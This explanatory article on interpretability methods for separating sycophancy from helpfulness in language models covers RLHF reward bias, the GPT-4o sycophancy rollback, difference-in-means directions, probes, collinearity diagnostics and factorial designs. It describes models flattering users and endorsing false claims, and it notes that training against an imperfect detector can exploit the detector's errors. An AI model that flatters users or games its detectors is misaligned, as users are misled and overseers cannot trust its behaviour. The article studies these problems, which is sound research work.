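# Separating entangled behavioural concepts, such as sycophancy and helpfulness, inside language models

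## Sycophancy, helpfulness and three senses of entanglement

Sycophancy in large language models is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the situation warrant. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these models, have looked for the part of a model that produces sycophancy, hoping to monitor or reduce it. This is difficult because sycophantic and helpful answers are both often friendly, responsive and well liked. A researcher looking for sycophancy may instead find helpfulness, or something the two share.

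Suppose a user shows a chatbot two drafts of a cover letter, says the second is clearly stronger, and asks whether the chatbot agrees. The chatbot says it does. This could be flattery, in which case the model would have endorsed whichever draft the user favoured. It could be a correct judgement, since the second draft may well be better. It could also be compliance, since the user more or less asked for confirmation. A single transcript cannot distinguish these explanations, because the reply is the same in each case. Swapping the user's opinion while keeping the drafts fixed would show whether the answer ignores the drafts. Telling flattery from compliance would take a further variation, such as a user who states the same opinion but asks for criticism.

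### Two labels that share part of their meaning

Definitions of sycophancy differ in breadth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as sycophantic when it endorses what the user claims or prefers in a situation that calls for pushback. The "social sycophancy" described in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is broader still and covers affirmation of the user's actions and self-image. For example, if a user confesses to having done something wrong and the model answers that they did what was right for them, the model contradicts the user's literal claim but still validates the user.

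Experiments need a narrower definition of sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compare the user's claim, the model's answer and the true answer. Sycophantic agreement occurs when the model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers a neutral question correctly. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and a model that can do the subtraction also says 5. The neutral question excludes cases where the model says 5 because it can't do the arithmetic. Genuine agreement occurs when the model repeats a true claim. Exaggerated compliments to the user count as a separate trait, sycophantic praise, whether or not the answer is right.

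Helpfulness has no comparably tight definition. Roughly, it is how well a response as a whole serves what the user is trying to achieve, which depends on accuracy, clarity, tone and how well the response follows instructions. Agreement also contributes when the user is right. The critique *Helpful, harmless, honest?* suggests that sycophancy may be "an artefact of helpfulness taken to the extreme", since assuming that the user is right makes a response look more helpful. A rater who cannot check a claim can judge only how helpful the response looks.

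So the two labels overlap in meaning, and they also often apply together, because in many ordinary conversations the user is right and the useful answer agrees. More data can break this correlation if it includes cases where only one trait is present, such as a courteous correction that saves the user from a mistake. The overlap in meaning remains however much data is collected, so somebody has to decide before labelling begins whether, for example, a comforting half-truth told to a distressed user counts as help.

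### How training makes the traits rise together

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the response they prefer from each pair they are shown. A second model, called the reward model or preference model, learns to predict these choices and scores each response. Training then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Sycophancy can arise from this process without anyone asking for it. In one widely used dataset from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves, so the reward model's measure of helpfulness came to include whatever swayed their choices.

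Sharma and colleagues examined what had influenced the raters' choices. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of that dataset using 23 features, such as whether one response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight in predicting which response the rater chose. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. With the other features held fixed, matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, though no single feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful responses. Two of the features were themselves entangled, because the effects of matching the user's stated beliefs and matching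 their implied beliefs were hard to separate statistically. Sharma and colleagues therefore reported only the combined effect.

Another test in the same work used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, although the sycophantic response still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% is therefore probably due to the model favouring detailed, well-written answers, which is closer to favouring helpfulness.

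Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement varies with the dataset and the kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded responses in three preference datasets, taking into account whether each user's claim was valid. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. In the first two datasets, raters favoured validation by about 14 points when the user made a valid factual claim, where agreement is usually apt. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured it by 23.4 points on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. Even when the agreement in a dataset is deserved, a model trained on it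 can learn to associate agreement in general with reward. This is an inference from the labels, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets.

How a modest tilt in the reward turns into behaviour is a question with an exact answer, at least for an idealised version of RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that training raises the rate of a behaviour when that behaviour covaries, among the untrained model's own responses, with an exponential function of the reward. For light training the condition becomes simple. Let *p* be the model's initial rate of agreeing with a false claim and β the strength of the optimisation. Then

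change in agreement ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

If the model initially agrees 40% of the time, β is 1, and agreeing responses score 0.2 higher on average, agreement rises by about 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or five percentage points. If the model almost never agrees with the false claim at first, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and agreement barely rises. The formula holds for any behaviour one can score, including helpfulness. A reward that favours both traits will therefore increase both, and comparing the model before and after training cannot by itself show which internal change belongs to which trait.

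Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring of several responses made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as they had predicted. The effect of preference training on sycophancy thus depends on the prompt.

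The overlap in meaning can enter the reward directly when another AI model grades the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social-harmony rubric included an instruction to favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards based on twenty such rubrics and on twenty opposite ones. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions.

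Something similar happened in April 2025 to ChatGPT, a widely used product. That month, its developer, OpenAI, had listed maximising helpfulness first among the general principles in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. Two weeks later, on 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Internal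 tests had looked good and trial users had liked the model. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Because several changes were made at once, the account does not show how much each contributed.

Trial users liked the model, which fits what Cheng and colleagues later found. In three preregistered experiments, 2,405 participants read or chatted about interpersonal conflicts with an AI that either endorsed the user's conduct or disapproved of it. Participants rated the endorsing responses 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. One experiment also varied whether the tone was warm or machine-like. This made no significant difference to those judgements,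 so friendliness alone does not explain them. The figures compare endorsement with disapproval because there was no neutral condition; participants tended to read neutral responses as approval. An average user rating of "quality" evidently reflects both sycophancy and helpfulness.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers, each of which does one round of computation. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for each token. This list is called an activation and can have thousands of entries.

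Layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. If the list is (1, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 0.5), the list becomes (1, 0.5). Later layers can therefore read what an early layer wrote, unless a layer in between has overwritten it.

A researcher can locate a trait in a model's activations by computing a difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on examples with the trait minus the average on examples without it. If activations average (3, 1) on flattering answers and (1, 1) on plain ones, the direction for flattery is (2, 0).

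A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a trait from a model's activations. Given the activations (2.8, 1.1), it might put the chance of flattery at 95%. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but the model may not use that information.

Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or removes the direction, and watches the output. For example, adding half of the direction (2, 0) to the activation (1, 1) gives (2, 1). If the answers become more flattering, the direction has some causal influence on flattery. Anthropic's "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy rely on both subtracting averages and steering.

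All of these methods except steering itself begin with labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need them. It is a separate network that learns to convert each activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and to approximately reconstruct the activation from that list. For example, 40 of 16,000 features might be active on a given token. A researcher who notices that feature 812 activates mainly on compliments may name it "praise", but that name is an interpretation, and the feature may also respond to other things.

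### Correlated labels, overlapping directions and side effects

When researchers call two traits entangled, they can mean any of three things. The labels may be correlated, meaning that the traits tend to be present or absent together in the examples studied. The directions found for the two traits in the model's activations may overlap, which means they are not perpendicular. Or there may be side effects, where an intervention aimed at one trait also changes the other. Each of these can occur without the other two, even in a toy model with two numbers per activation.

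Two traits can have **correlated labels** even when the model represents them separately. Suppose flattery adds (1, 0) to the activation and helpfulness adds (0, 1). The labels are strongly correlated because, out of 100 answers, 45 are both flattering and helpful, 45 are neither, 5 are only flattering and 5 are only helpful. A researcher who compares flattering with plain answers, first among the helpful ones and then among the unhelpful ones, finds (1, 0) both times. The same procedure gives (0, 1) for helpfulness, so the directions are perpendicular. If later layers take flattery from the first number and helpfulness from the second, steering along one direction doesn't change the other trait. This procedure requires the ten answers that have one trait without the other. Comparing the average of all flattering answers with the average of all plain ones would mix the two directions.

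**Overlapping directions alone.** Now take 25 answers of each kind, so that the labels are uncorrelated, and let helpfulness add (1, 1) while flattery still adds (1, 0). The two directions are 45 degrees apart. Suppose later layers read helpfulness from the second number and flattery from the first number minus the second. Adding (1, 0) then raises flattery by one and leaves helpfulness unchanged, while adding (1, 1) raises helpfulness by one and leaves flattery unchanged. Neither has a side effect, even though the directions overlap, because side effects depend on how the rest of the model reads the activation.

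**Side effects alone.** This example keeps the 25 answers of each kind and returns to the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Later layers now rescale every activation to length one, much as real models normalise theirs, and an answer counts as helpful if its second number then exceeds 0.5. Unsteered answers with both traits still count as helpful, since (1, 1) becomes about (0.71, 0.71). But steering a helpful answer, (0, 1), by adding four times the flattery direction gives (4, 1), which rescales to about (0.97, 0.24), so the answer is no longer helpful. The strength of the steering caused this, and it could not have been predicted from the labels or the angle between the directions.

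Real models show side effects of this last kind, whatever their mechanism. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most of the features they found tracked one of these concepts, yet steering a single feature often changed several. Training can also have side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on responses rewritten to sound warmer while conveying the same content. Errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style roughly preserved or improved their accuracy, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the errors. However, Ibrahim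 and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold texts may have differed in other ways too, so the same question of attribution arises for "warmth" as for "sycophancy".

### What a separation would make possible

The practical test of a separation is whether someone can reduce one trait and keep the other. A developer would want a model to stop praising weak essays and stop accepting that 18 − 12 is 5, but still confirm that 18 − 12 is 6. Reducing agreement in general would fail this test because, although it would lower the sycophancy score, it would also make the model dispute true claims. An evaluation containing only false claims would miss this damage, which is why Vennemeyer and colleagues varied both whether the user's claim was correct and whether the model agreed with it.

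Monitoring has the same requirement. An alarm that responds to any agreement would go off whenever the model agreed with a user who was right, and the people reading the alerts would soon ignore them.

Shapira and colleagues work out a targeted correction to training that subtracts a penalty from the reward when the response agrees with a user's false stance and leaves the reward unchanged otherwise. Of all the policies that keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The derivation assumes a detector that recognises agreement and a way of knowing which stances are false. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a probe on the model's activations as the detector, but warn that training against an imperfect one risks exploiting its errors. If the probe had learned to detect helpfulness as well as agreement,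 training would penalise both.

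## How correlated traits bias and destabilise an attribution

When most flattering answers are also helpful, subtracting the average plain answer from the average flattering one gives a mixture of two directions. A short calculation shows the proportions of that mixture. Write the activation for one answer as

h = m + s·a + u·b + noise.

Here *s* is 1 if the answer is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't, and *u* labels helpfulness the same way. The average activation of an answer with neither trait is *m*. Sycophancy adds the direction *a*, and helpfulness adds *b*. The noise covers everything else about the answer and averages zero for every combination of labels. The equation assumes that the traits' effects add, so sycophancy shifts the activation by *a* whether or not the answer is also helpful.

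### Omitted-trait bias

In the difference-in-means direction for sycophancy, the constant *m* cancels and the noise averages out. All of *a* remains, because *s* is 1 for the sycophantic answers and 0 for the rest. The helpfulness term cancels only if both groups contain the same share of helpful answers. Otherwise the result is

a + (share helpful among sycophantic answers − share helpful among the rest) × b.

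If each label applies to half the answers, the difference in brackets equals *r*, the correlation between the two labels. The estimated direction for sycophancy is then a + r·b and, by the same argument, the one for helpfulness is b + r·a. Statisticians call the extra term in each estimate omitted-variable bias, because it comes from leaving out the other trait.

Suppose again that we have 100 answers, of which 45 are both sycophantic and helpful, 45 are neither, and 5 are of each mixed kind. Among the sycophantic answers 90% are helpful, and among the rest 10% are, so *r* is 0.8. If *a* is (1, 0) and *b* is (0, 1), the estimated directions are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 1.6/1.64, or 0.976, while the true cosine is 0. A researcher might well conclude from these estimates that the model hardly distinguishes sycophancy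 from helpfulness, when it represents them completely separately. A million answers with the same mix would also give 0.976, because the error isn't caused by having too few answers.

The estimate can produce a direction for a trait that the model doesn't represent. If *a* is zero, the "sycophancy direction" is 0.8·b, which points along helpfulness. A probe that reads only helpfulness would still label sycophancy correctly in 90 of the 100 answers, but it would be right only half the time on a test set with 25 answers for each combination of the two traits.

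When labels are unbalanced, the correlation can understate the problem. Suppose 10% of answers are sycophantic, half of all answers are helpful, and 90% of the sycophantic ones are helpful. The correlation is only 0.27, but 90% of sycophantic answers are helpful compared with about 46% of the others, so the estimated sycophancy direction is a + 0.44·b. Many traits that matter for safety are rare in ordinary data, so unbalanced labels may be the more typical case.

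Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 2026) deliberately produced this bias in a language model. For ten concepts from a steering benchmark, they computed mean-based directions from two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one in which about 90% of the examples shared a topic. With the skewed data, the concept directions had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. The steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. It rose to 0.583 when they used the known topic labels to remove the topic's component from the directions, which is good evidence that the contamination caused the loss.

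The omitted trait may be as simple as the word a model outputs. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. On contradictory pairs, nearly all successes were cases where the model output "contradiction", and nearly all failures were cases where it output "entailment". Subtracting the average activations for failures from those for successes therefore gives a direction for preferring one output label, regardless of what the model understands about contradiction.

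For sycophancy, an obvious candidate for the omitted trait is agreement in general. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) subtracted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average activation before agreeing from its average before disagreeing, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it answered. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with either side, such as cats against dogs, but it also fell by 14% on well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Before steering, the model had accepted both kinds of statement at similar rates (93% and 96%), so the direction affects sycophantic agreement more strongly but is not specific to it.

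### Fitting both labels together

Including a known omitted trait in the regression corrects the bias. Regressing the activations on both labels finds the values of *m*, *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of squared errors. In the example with 100 answers, this is equivalent to making the comparison separately among the 50 helpful and the 50 unhelpful answers, as before, and averaging the two differences, which gives an unbiased estimate of *a*.

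The cost is precision, because each comparison sets 45 answers against only 5. If the noise in one entry of the activation has variance σ², the estimate of that entry of *a* has variance ½ × (1/45 + 1/5) × σ², which is about 0.111σ². With 25 answers of each kind it would be 0.04σ². The ratio between these two numbers, 2.8, is the **variance inflation factor**. In general it equals

1/(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of one label's variance that the other labels predict. With two labels R² is r², so a correlation of 0.8 gives 1/(1 − 0.64), or 2.8, and a correlation of 0.98 gives about 25.

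A correlation of 0.98 could come from 1,000 answers, of which 495 have both traits, 495 have neither, 5 have only the first, and 5 have only the second. The variance of the joint estimate is then 0.101σ², hardly better than with the original 100 answers, because the 900 extra answers include no new answers with only one trait. Adding ten such answers to the original dataset, five of each kind, would reduce the variance to 0.061σ².

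Whether the joint fit is worth its extra noise depends on the size of the dataset. With the 100 answers, it estimates an entry more accurately on average only if helpfulness shifts that entry by more than about a third of the noise's standard deviation. Many of an activation's thousands of entries may shift by less. With 10,000 answers in the same proportions, a shift of a thirtieth of a standard deviation is enough, because more data reduces the noise in the estimate but not the bias that the joint fit removes.

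In small samples, joint fitting can also make sycophancy and helpfulness look opposed when their directions are perpendicular. If the labels are positively correlated, an error that makes the estimate of *a* too large tends to make the estimate of *b* too small, which can give the two estimates a negative cosine. Estimating *a* from one half of the answers and *b* from the other avoids this, but makes each estimate noisier.

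Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, compared the two procedures in a vision-language model, which represents images and captions in a common space. Another model labelled photographs of objects for 256 visual concepts, such as "red" and "round". The typical overlap between concept directions, measured as the root mean square of their cosines, was 0.171 with differences between group averages and 0.111 with a joint fit on the same representations. By this measure, accounting for which concepts occur together removed about a third of the apparent overlap. The rest may be real, or it may come from unlabelled concepts, since a joint fit controls only for the labels it includes.

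Separating directions can make them worse detectors. In Zhou and Gerych's tests on new images, group averages scored 0.907 at predicting whether a concept was present, while their full method, which combines the joint fit with further training to push the directions apart, scored 0.868. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A group-average direction for "apple" can include redness, which helps prediction as long as most apples in the test images are red. This mixed direction may therefore be preferable for predicting a label, but it is less suitable for finding out what the label corresponds to inside the model.

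### What the usual diagnostics measure

Regression textbooks discuss collinearity, or near-redundancy among explanatory variables, at length, and one might expect their standard checks to catch the example with *r* = 0.8. The main checks are the variance inflation factor, the **condition index** and the variance-decomposition proportions. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch developed the last two in *Regression Diagnostics* (1980).

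The calculation finds the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the labels. Each eigenvalue measures how much the labels vary along one of several independent combinations. For two balanced labels, these combinations are the sum, whose eigenvalue of 1 + *r* measures how much the traits vary together, and the difference, whose eigenvalue of 1 − *r* measures how much they vary apart. The documentation of the statistics package SAS defines a combination's condition index as the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the combination's own. For the difference, this is √(1.8/0.2), or 3, at *r* = 0.8 and about 10 at *r* = 0.98.

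The variance-decomposition proportions then show where the uncertainty in each coefficient comes from. Each variance inflation factor is a sum with one term per combination, and the term is the label's squared weight in the combination divided by the eigenvalue. Both squared weights are 0.5 here, so at *r* = 0.8

0.5/1.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 0.28 + 2.5 = 2.78.

The second term makes up 90% of the total for both labels, so most of the uncertainty about either direction comes from how seldom the traits differ. At *r* = 0.98 the proportion is 99%. The usual advice is to suspect a problem when a combination with a high condition index accounts for more than half the variance of two or more coefficients.

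Variance-decomposition proportions add little to the correlation when there are only two labels, but they are useful when there are several. Suppose sycophancy and warmth have a correlation of 0.98, accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.97, and the two pairs are unrelated. All four labels have high variance inflation factors (25 for the first pair, 17 for the second), but these factors don't show which labels are entangled with each other. The proportions do, because 99% of the variance in the sycophancy and warmth coefficient estimates comes from one combination of labels, while 98% of the variance in the accuracy and length estimates comes from another.

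The conventional warning thresholds for collinearity are far above the values in the two-trait example. According to SAS, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch took a condition index of 30 to 100 to indicate moderate to strong collinearity. Common thresholds for the variance inflation factor are 10 or a stricter 4. The labels with *r* = 0.8 therefore pass all these checks, even though the one-label comparisons produce almost identical directions that should be perpendicular.

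| Correlation between labels | Cosine of the difference-in-means directions (true value 0) | Variance inflation factor | Largest condition index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.976 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.98 | 1.000 | 25.3 | 9.9 |

The diagnostics correctly measure the loss of precision in a joint fit, but they don't measure the bias from leaving a trait out. A one-label comparison has a variance inflation factor of exactly 1 because it contains no second variable that could be correlated with the label.

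In the review *Collinearity* (2013), Dormann, Elith and colleagues simulated data with five kinds of relationship and eight degrees of collinearity. They found that estimates and later predictions began to deteriorate badly when the correlation between two explanatory variables exceeded about 0.7. Used as a rule of thumb, this threshold would have given a warning here, but it would miss *r* = 0.5, where the one-label directions have a cosine of 0.80.

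O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, criticised the thresholds for raising false alarms, because the precision of a coefficient also depends on the number of cases and on how much of the variation in the outcome the regression explains. In his worked example, one study has 100 cases, an inflation factor of 1.25, and explanatory variables that account for 40% of the variation. Its coefficient is three times its standard error. A second study has an inflation factor of 20, but it has 397 cases and its variables account for 90% of the variation. Its coefficient is 3.67 times its standard error, so its estimate is more precise even though the study fails the threshold. O'Brien therefore advises looking at the standard error itself.

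*The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that a variance inflation factor below some threshold is not a valid logical basis for dismissing the possibility that collinearity has produced a false positive. A report on trait directions would be more informative if it gave the number of answers in each of the four cells, the standard errors of the joint fit, and the cosine between the one-label and joint estimates of each direction.

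Interpretability researchers seldom compute these diagnostics on a model's activations, and studies of sycophancy do not seem to publish them for their trait labels. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used a version of the variance inflation factor, but to check the properties of the models it compared. One exception, from October 2026, concerns a different regression.

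### Explaining behaviour from trait scores

The regression discussed so far treats activations as the outcome and human labels as the explanatory variables, to estimate where a trait lies in the activations. Researchers also run a second regression to try to find out which trait a behaviour depends on. Its outcome is the behaviour, such as whether the model agrees with a false claim, and its explanatory variables are scores read from the activations, such as how far an activation extends along the sycophancy and helpfulness directions.

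Bias from the first regression makes the second less stable. If a researcher scores answers with the mixed directions (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), each score contains a good deal of the other trait. In the example, the correlation between the labels is 0.8, but the correlation between the scores is 0.976 to 0.997 if the noise is equally strong in all directions. This raises the variance inflation factor from 2.8 to between 21 and 183. With the true directions, the correlation between the scores would be at most 0.8.

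Values of that size occur in language models. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected features statistically associated with the model's answers in tasks such as naming capitals or adding numbers, then estimated how well the scores of other features predicted each selected feature's score. The median variance inflation factor was between 78 and 142 depending on the model, and it exceeded 10 for at least 96% of the selected features. The tasks did not involve sycophancy, but the results suggest that heavy redundancy is normal among scores of this kind.

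Regression coefficients are unstable when the predictors are correlated. Guo and colleagues first regressed the model's answer on a feature's score at the last token. When they added the same feature's scores at neighbouring tokens, the coefficient of the original score changed sign in 108 of 361 cases. The coefficients also overstated how much the output changes when someone raises the score directly. The effect calculated from the model's gradients was typically only 3–5% of what the coefficient implied, and these calculations matched small steering experiments almost perfectly. Redundancy between the scores is only part of the reason, because the regression also fits a straight line to a model whose response is nonlinear.

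A toy example shows the effect of redundancy alone. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the model copies only the second to its output. A regression on the first entry alone gives it a coefficient of 1, even though changing that entry has no effect on the output. If the regression includes both entries, any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. Collecting more ordinary data cannot show which coefficients are correct, because the two entries never differ in it.

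The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the best-known rule for dividing credit among inputs. It introduces the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The result still depends on what one assumes about the inputs not yet introduced. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes two versions. The conditional version, also called observational, infers the missing inputs from the known ones. The interventional version breaks the link between them and lets the missing inputs vary as they do in the data overall.

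Suppose two trait scores, *x₁* and *x₂*, are always equal. They average 0 across all answers, and both are 1 for the answer being explained. The model's output is *x₁*, so there is one unit of credit to divide between them.

- **Conditional.** Learning *x₁* = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1. So does learning *x₂* = 1, because it implies that *x₁* is 1 too. Whichever score comes first gets the whole unit, and the one that comes second gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each score gets one half.
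- **Interventional.** Setting *x₁* to 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1 in either order. Setting *x₂* to 1 never changes it. The first score gets the whole unit and the second gets nothing.

This matters even when the scores aren't identical. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that uses one yes-or-no input and ignores a second, which matches the first with some probability. If they match 90% of the time, their correlation is 0.8. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The conditional version of Shapley values then assigns 0.3 to the input the model uses and 0.2 to the one it ignores, so 40% of the credit goes to an input with no effect.

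Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued on causal grounds that the interventional version is the right one for judging how relevant an input is. Others disagree, partly about which question to ask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the interventional version as natural for debugging and finding mechanisms, and the conditional version as natural for measuring predictive importance. An auditor may also want the conditional version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where a model penalises people through a stand-in for a characteristic it never receives directly.

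The interventional version seems better for determining whether sycophancy or helpfulness drives a behaviour, because that question is about the model's workings. But it evaluates the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very high sycophancy score with a very low helpfulness score, and the model's response to these may reflect how it handles strange inputs. Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest that the size of the change matters. When they moved a feature by its largest observed value, the gradient-based predictions held up reasonably well, but at five times that distance the predictions failed for about two thirds of the selected features.

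### Remedies and what they cost

Dormann and colleagues concluded that statistics cannot separate collinear variables without some understanding of the mechanism. Language model researchers, who can write new prompts and edit activations, are better placed to separate such variables than the ecologists that paper was written for.

The most direct remedy is to add more **dissociating cases**, because they supply the missing information. In the earlier example, doubling them nearly halves the variance. The joint fit needs at least some of these cases to have a unique solution, and methods that learn concepts without labels have a similar requirement. Discarding answers until all four cells have five removes the bias from a simple difference in means, but it leaves only 20 answers and a variance of 0.2σ², compared with 0.111σ² for a joint fit to all 100.

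Rare cells are also sensitive to labelling errors. If annotators get the helpfulness label wrong 2% of the time, about one of the 45 answers with both traits will be mislabelled as only sycophantic, joining a cell that had just five answers. About 15% of that cell is then wrong, and the joint estimate of *a* depends heavily on it. Checking the dissociating cases by hand is therefore more useful than checking a random sample. Specially written cases may also differ from natural ones in style or length, which introduces a new omitted trait.

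A **ridge penalty** stabilises the joint fit by favouring small coefficients. Zhou and Gerych used one because some of their 256 labels were rare or correlated. The penalty reduces variance but brings back some of the omitted-trait bias, because it shrinks the poorly measured difference between the traits much more than the well-measured sum. In the example, a penalty of 0.2, equal to the smaller eigenvalue, multiplies the sum by 0.9 and the difference by 0.5, so the estimate of *a* becomes 0.7·a + 0.2·b. The cosine between the two estimated directions is then 0.53. As the penalty grows, the estimate's direction approaches that of a + 0.8·b, which is the direction the one-label comparison gives. Reports of ridge directions should therefore show how the cosine changes with the penalty.

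The penalty has a similar effect in the regression of behaviour on scores. When two scores are identical, it gives each a coefficient of about one half, even if the model uses only one of them. The coefficients are now stable across samples, but the equal split comes from the penalty, not from the model.

Researchers can also report a **joint effect** and leave open how it divides between the traits. Data in which two traits rarely differ can still give a precise estimate of the sum of their effects. In the example, the variance of the estimated sum a + b is one ninth that of the difference a − b. Sharma and colleagues did this when they combined the effects of matching a user's stated and implied beliefs. However, developers can't use a joint effect to determine whether removing sycophancy would damage helpfulness. If researchers instead drop one of the two traits from the regression, the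 remaining coefficient includes part of the dropped trait's effect.

Finally, resampling shows whether an attribution would hold up on a different sample of data. Suppose a researcher scores 100 answers yes or no for helpfulness and for sycophancy, then regresses a behaviour on the two scores. If the true effect of helpfulness is larger by half the noise's standard deviation, the regression wrongly ranks sycophancy above helpfulness about 4% of the time when the scores are uncorrelated, and about 21% of the time when their correlation is 0.8. Repeating the regression on many random resamples of the answers would reveal this instability, because the trait with the larger estimated effect would often change between resamples.

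The resampling has to treat related examples as a group. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct trivia answer when the user objects. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, they tested a difference-in-means direction on the same conversations they had used to compute it. It ranked a conversation in which the model gave in above one in which it held firm 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they left out all conversations about a question and tested the direction on those, the figure was 53%. Leaving out single conversations would not have been enough, because conversations about the same question are nearly identical.

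With more data, the best scores on held-out questions were 58% and 55% in the two models, well below the 70% that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. They also shuffled the labels to measure what the method scores by chance, and only the 58% was slightly above the range of those scores. The same method detected perfectly whether the user had objected, so it can find a direction when there is a strong one. Both models are small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the result applies only to activations at the last token before the reply.

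These checks catch instability and overfitting, but not omitted-trait bias. About nine in ten sycophantic answers are helpful in almost any resample of the 100 answers, and also in the answers left out for testing. So the one-label direction is close to a + 0.8·b every time and predicts the sycophancy label well on the left-out answers.

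## Experiments that vary agreement and correctness separately

Researchers who write their own examples can prevent two traits from being correlated. The usual method is a **factorial design**, which combines every value of one factor with every value of the others, ideally using each combination equally often. Crossing agreement with correctness gives four kinds of reply. The table has an example of each for the question "What is 18 − 12?"

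| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | User says 6, model says 6 (genuine agreement) | User says 5, model says 5 (sycophantic agreement) |
| Model disagrees | User says 5, model says 6 (correct disagreement) | User says 6, model says 5 (incorrect disagreement) |

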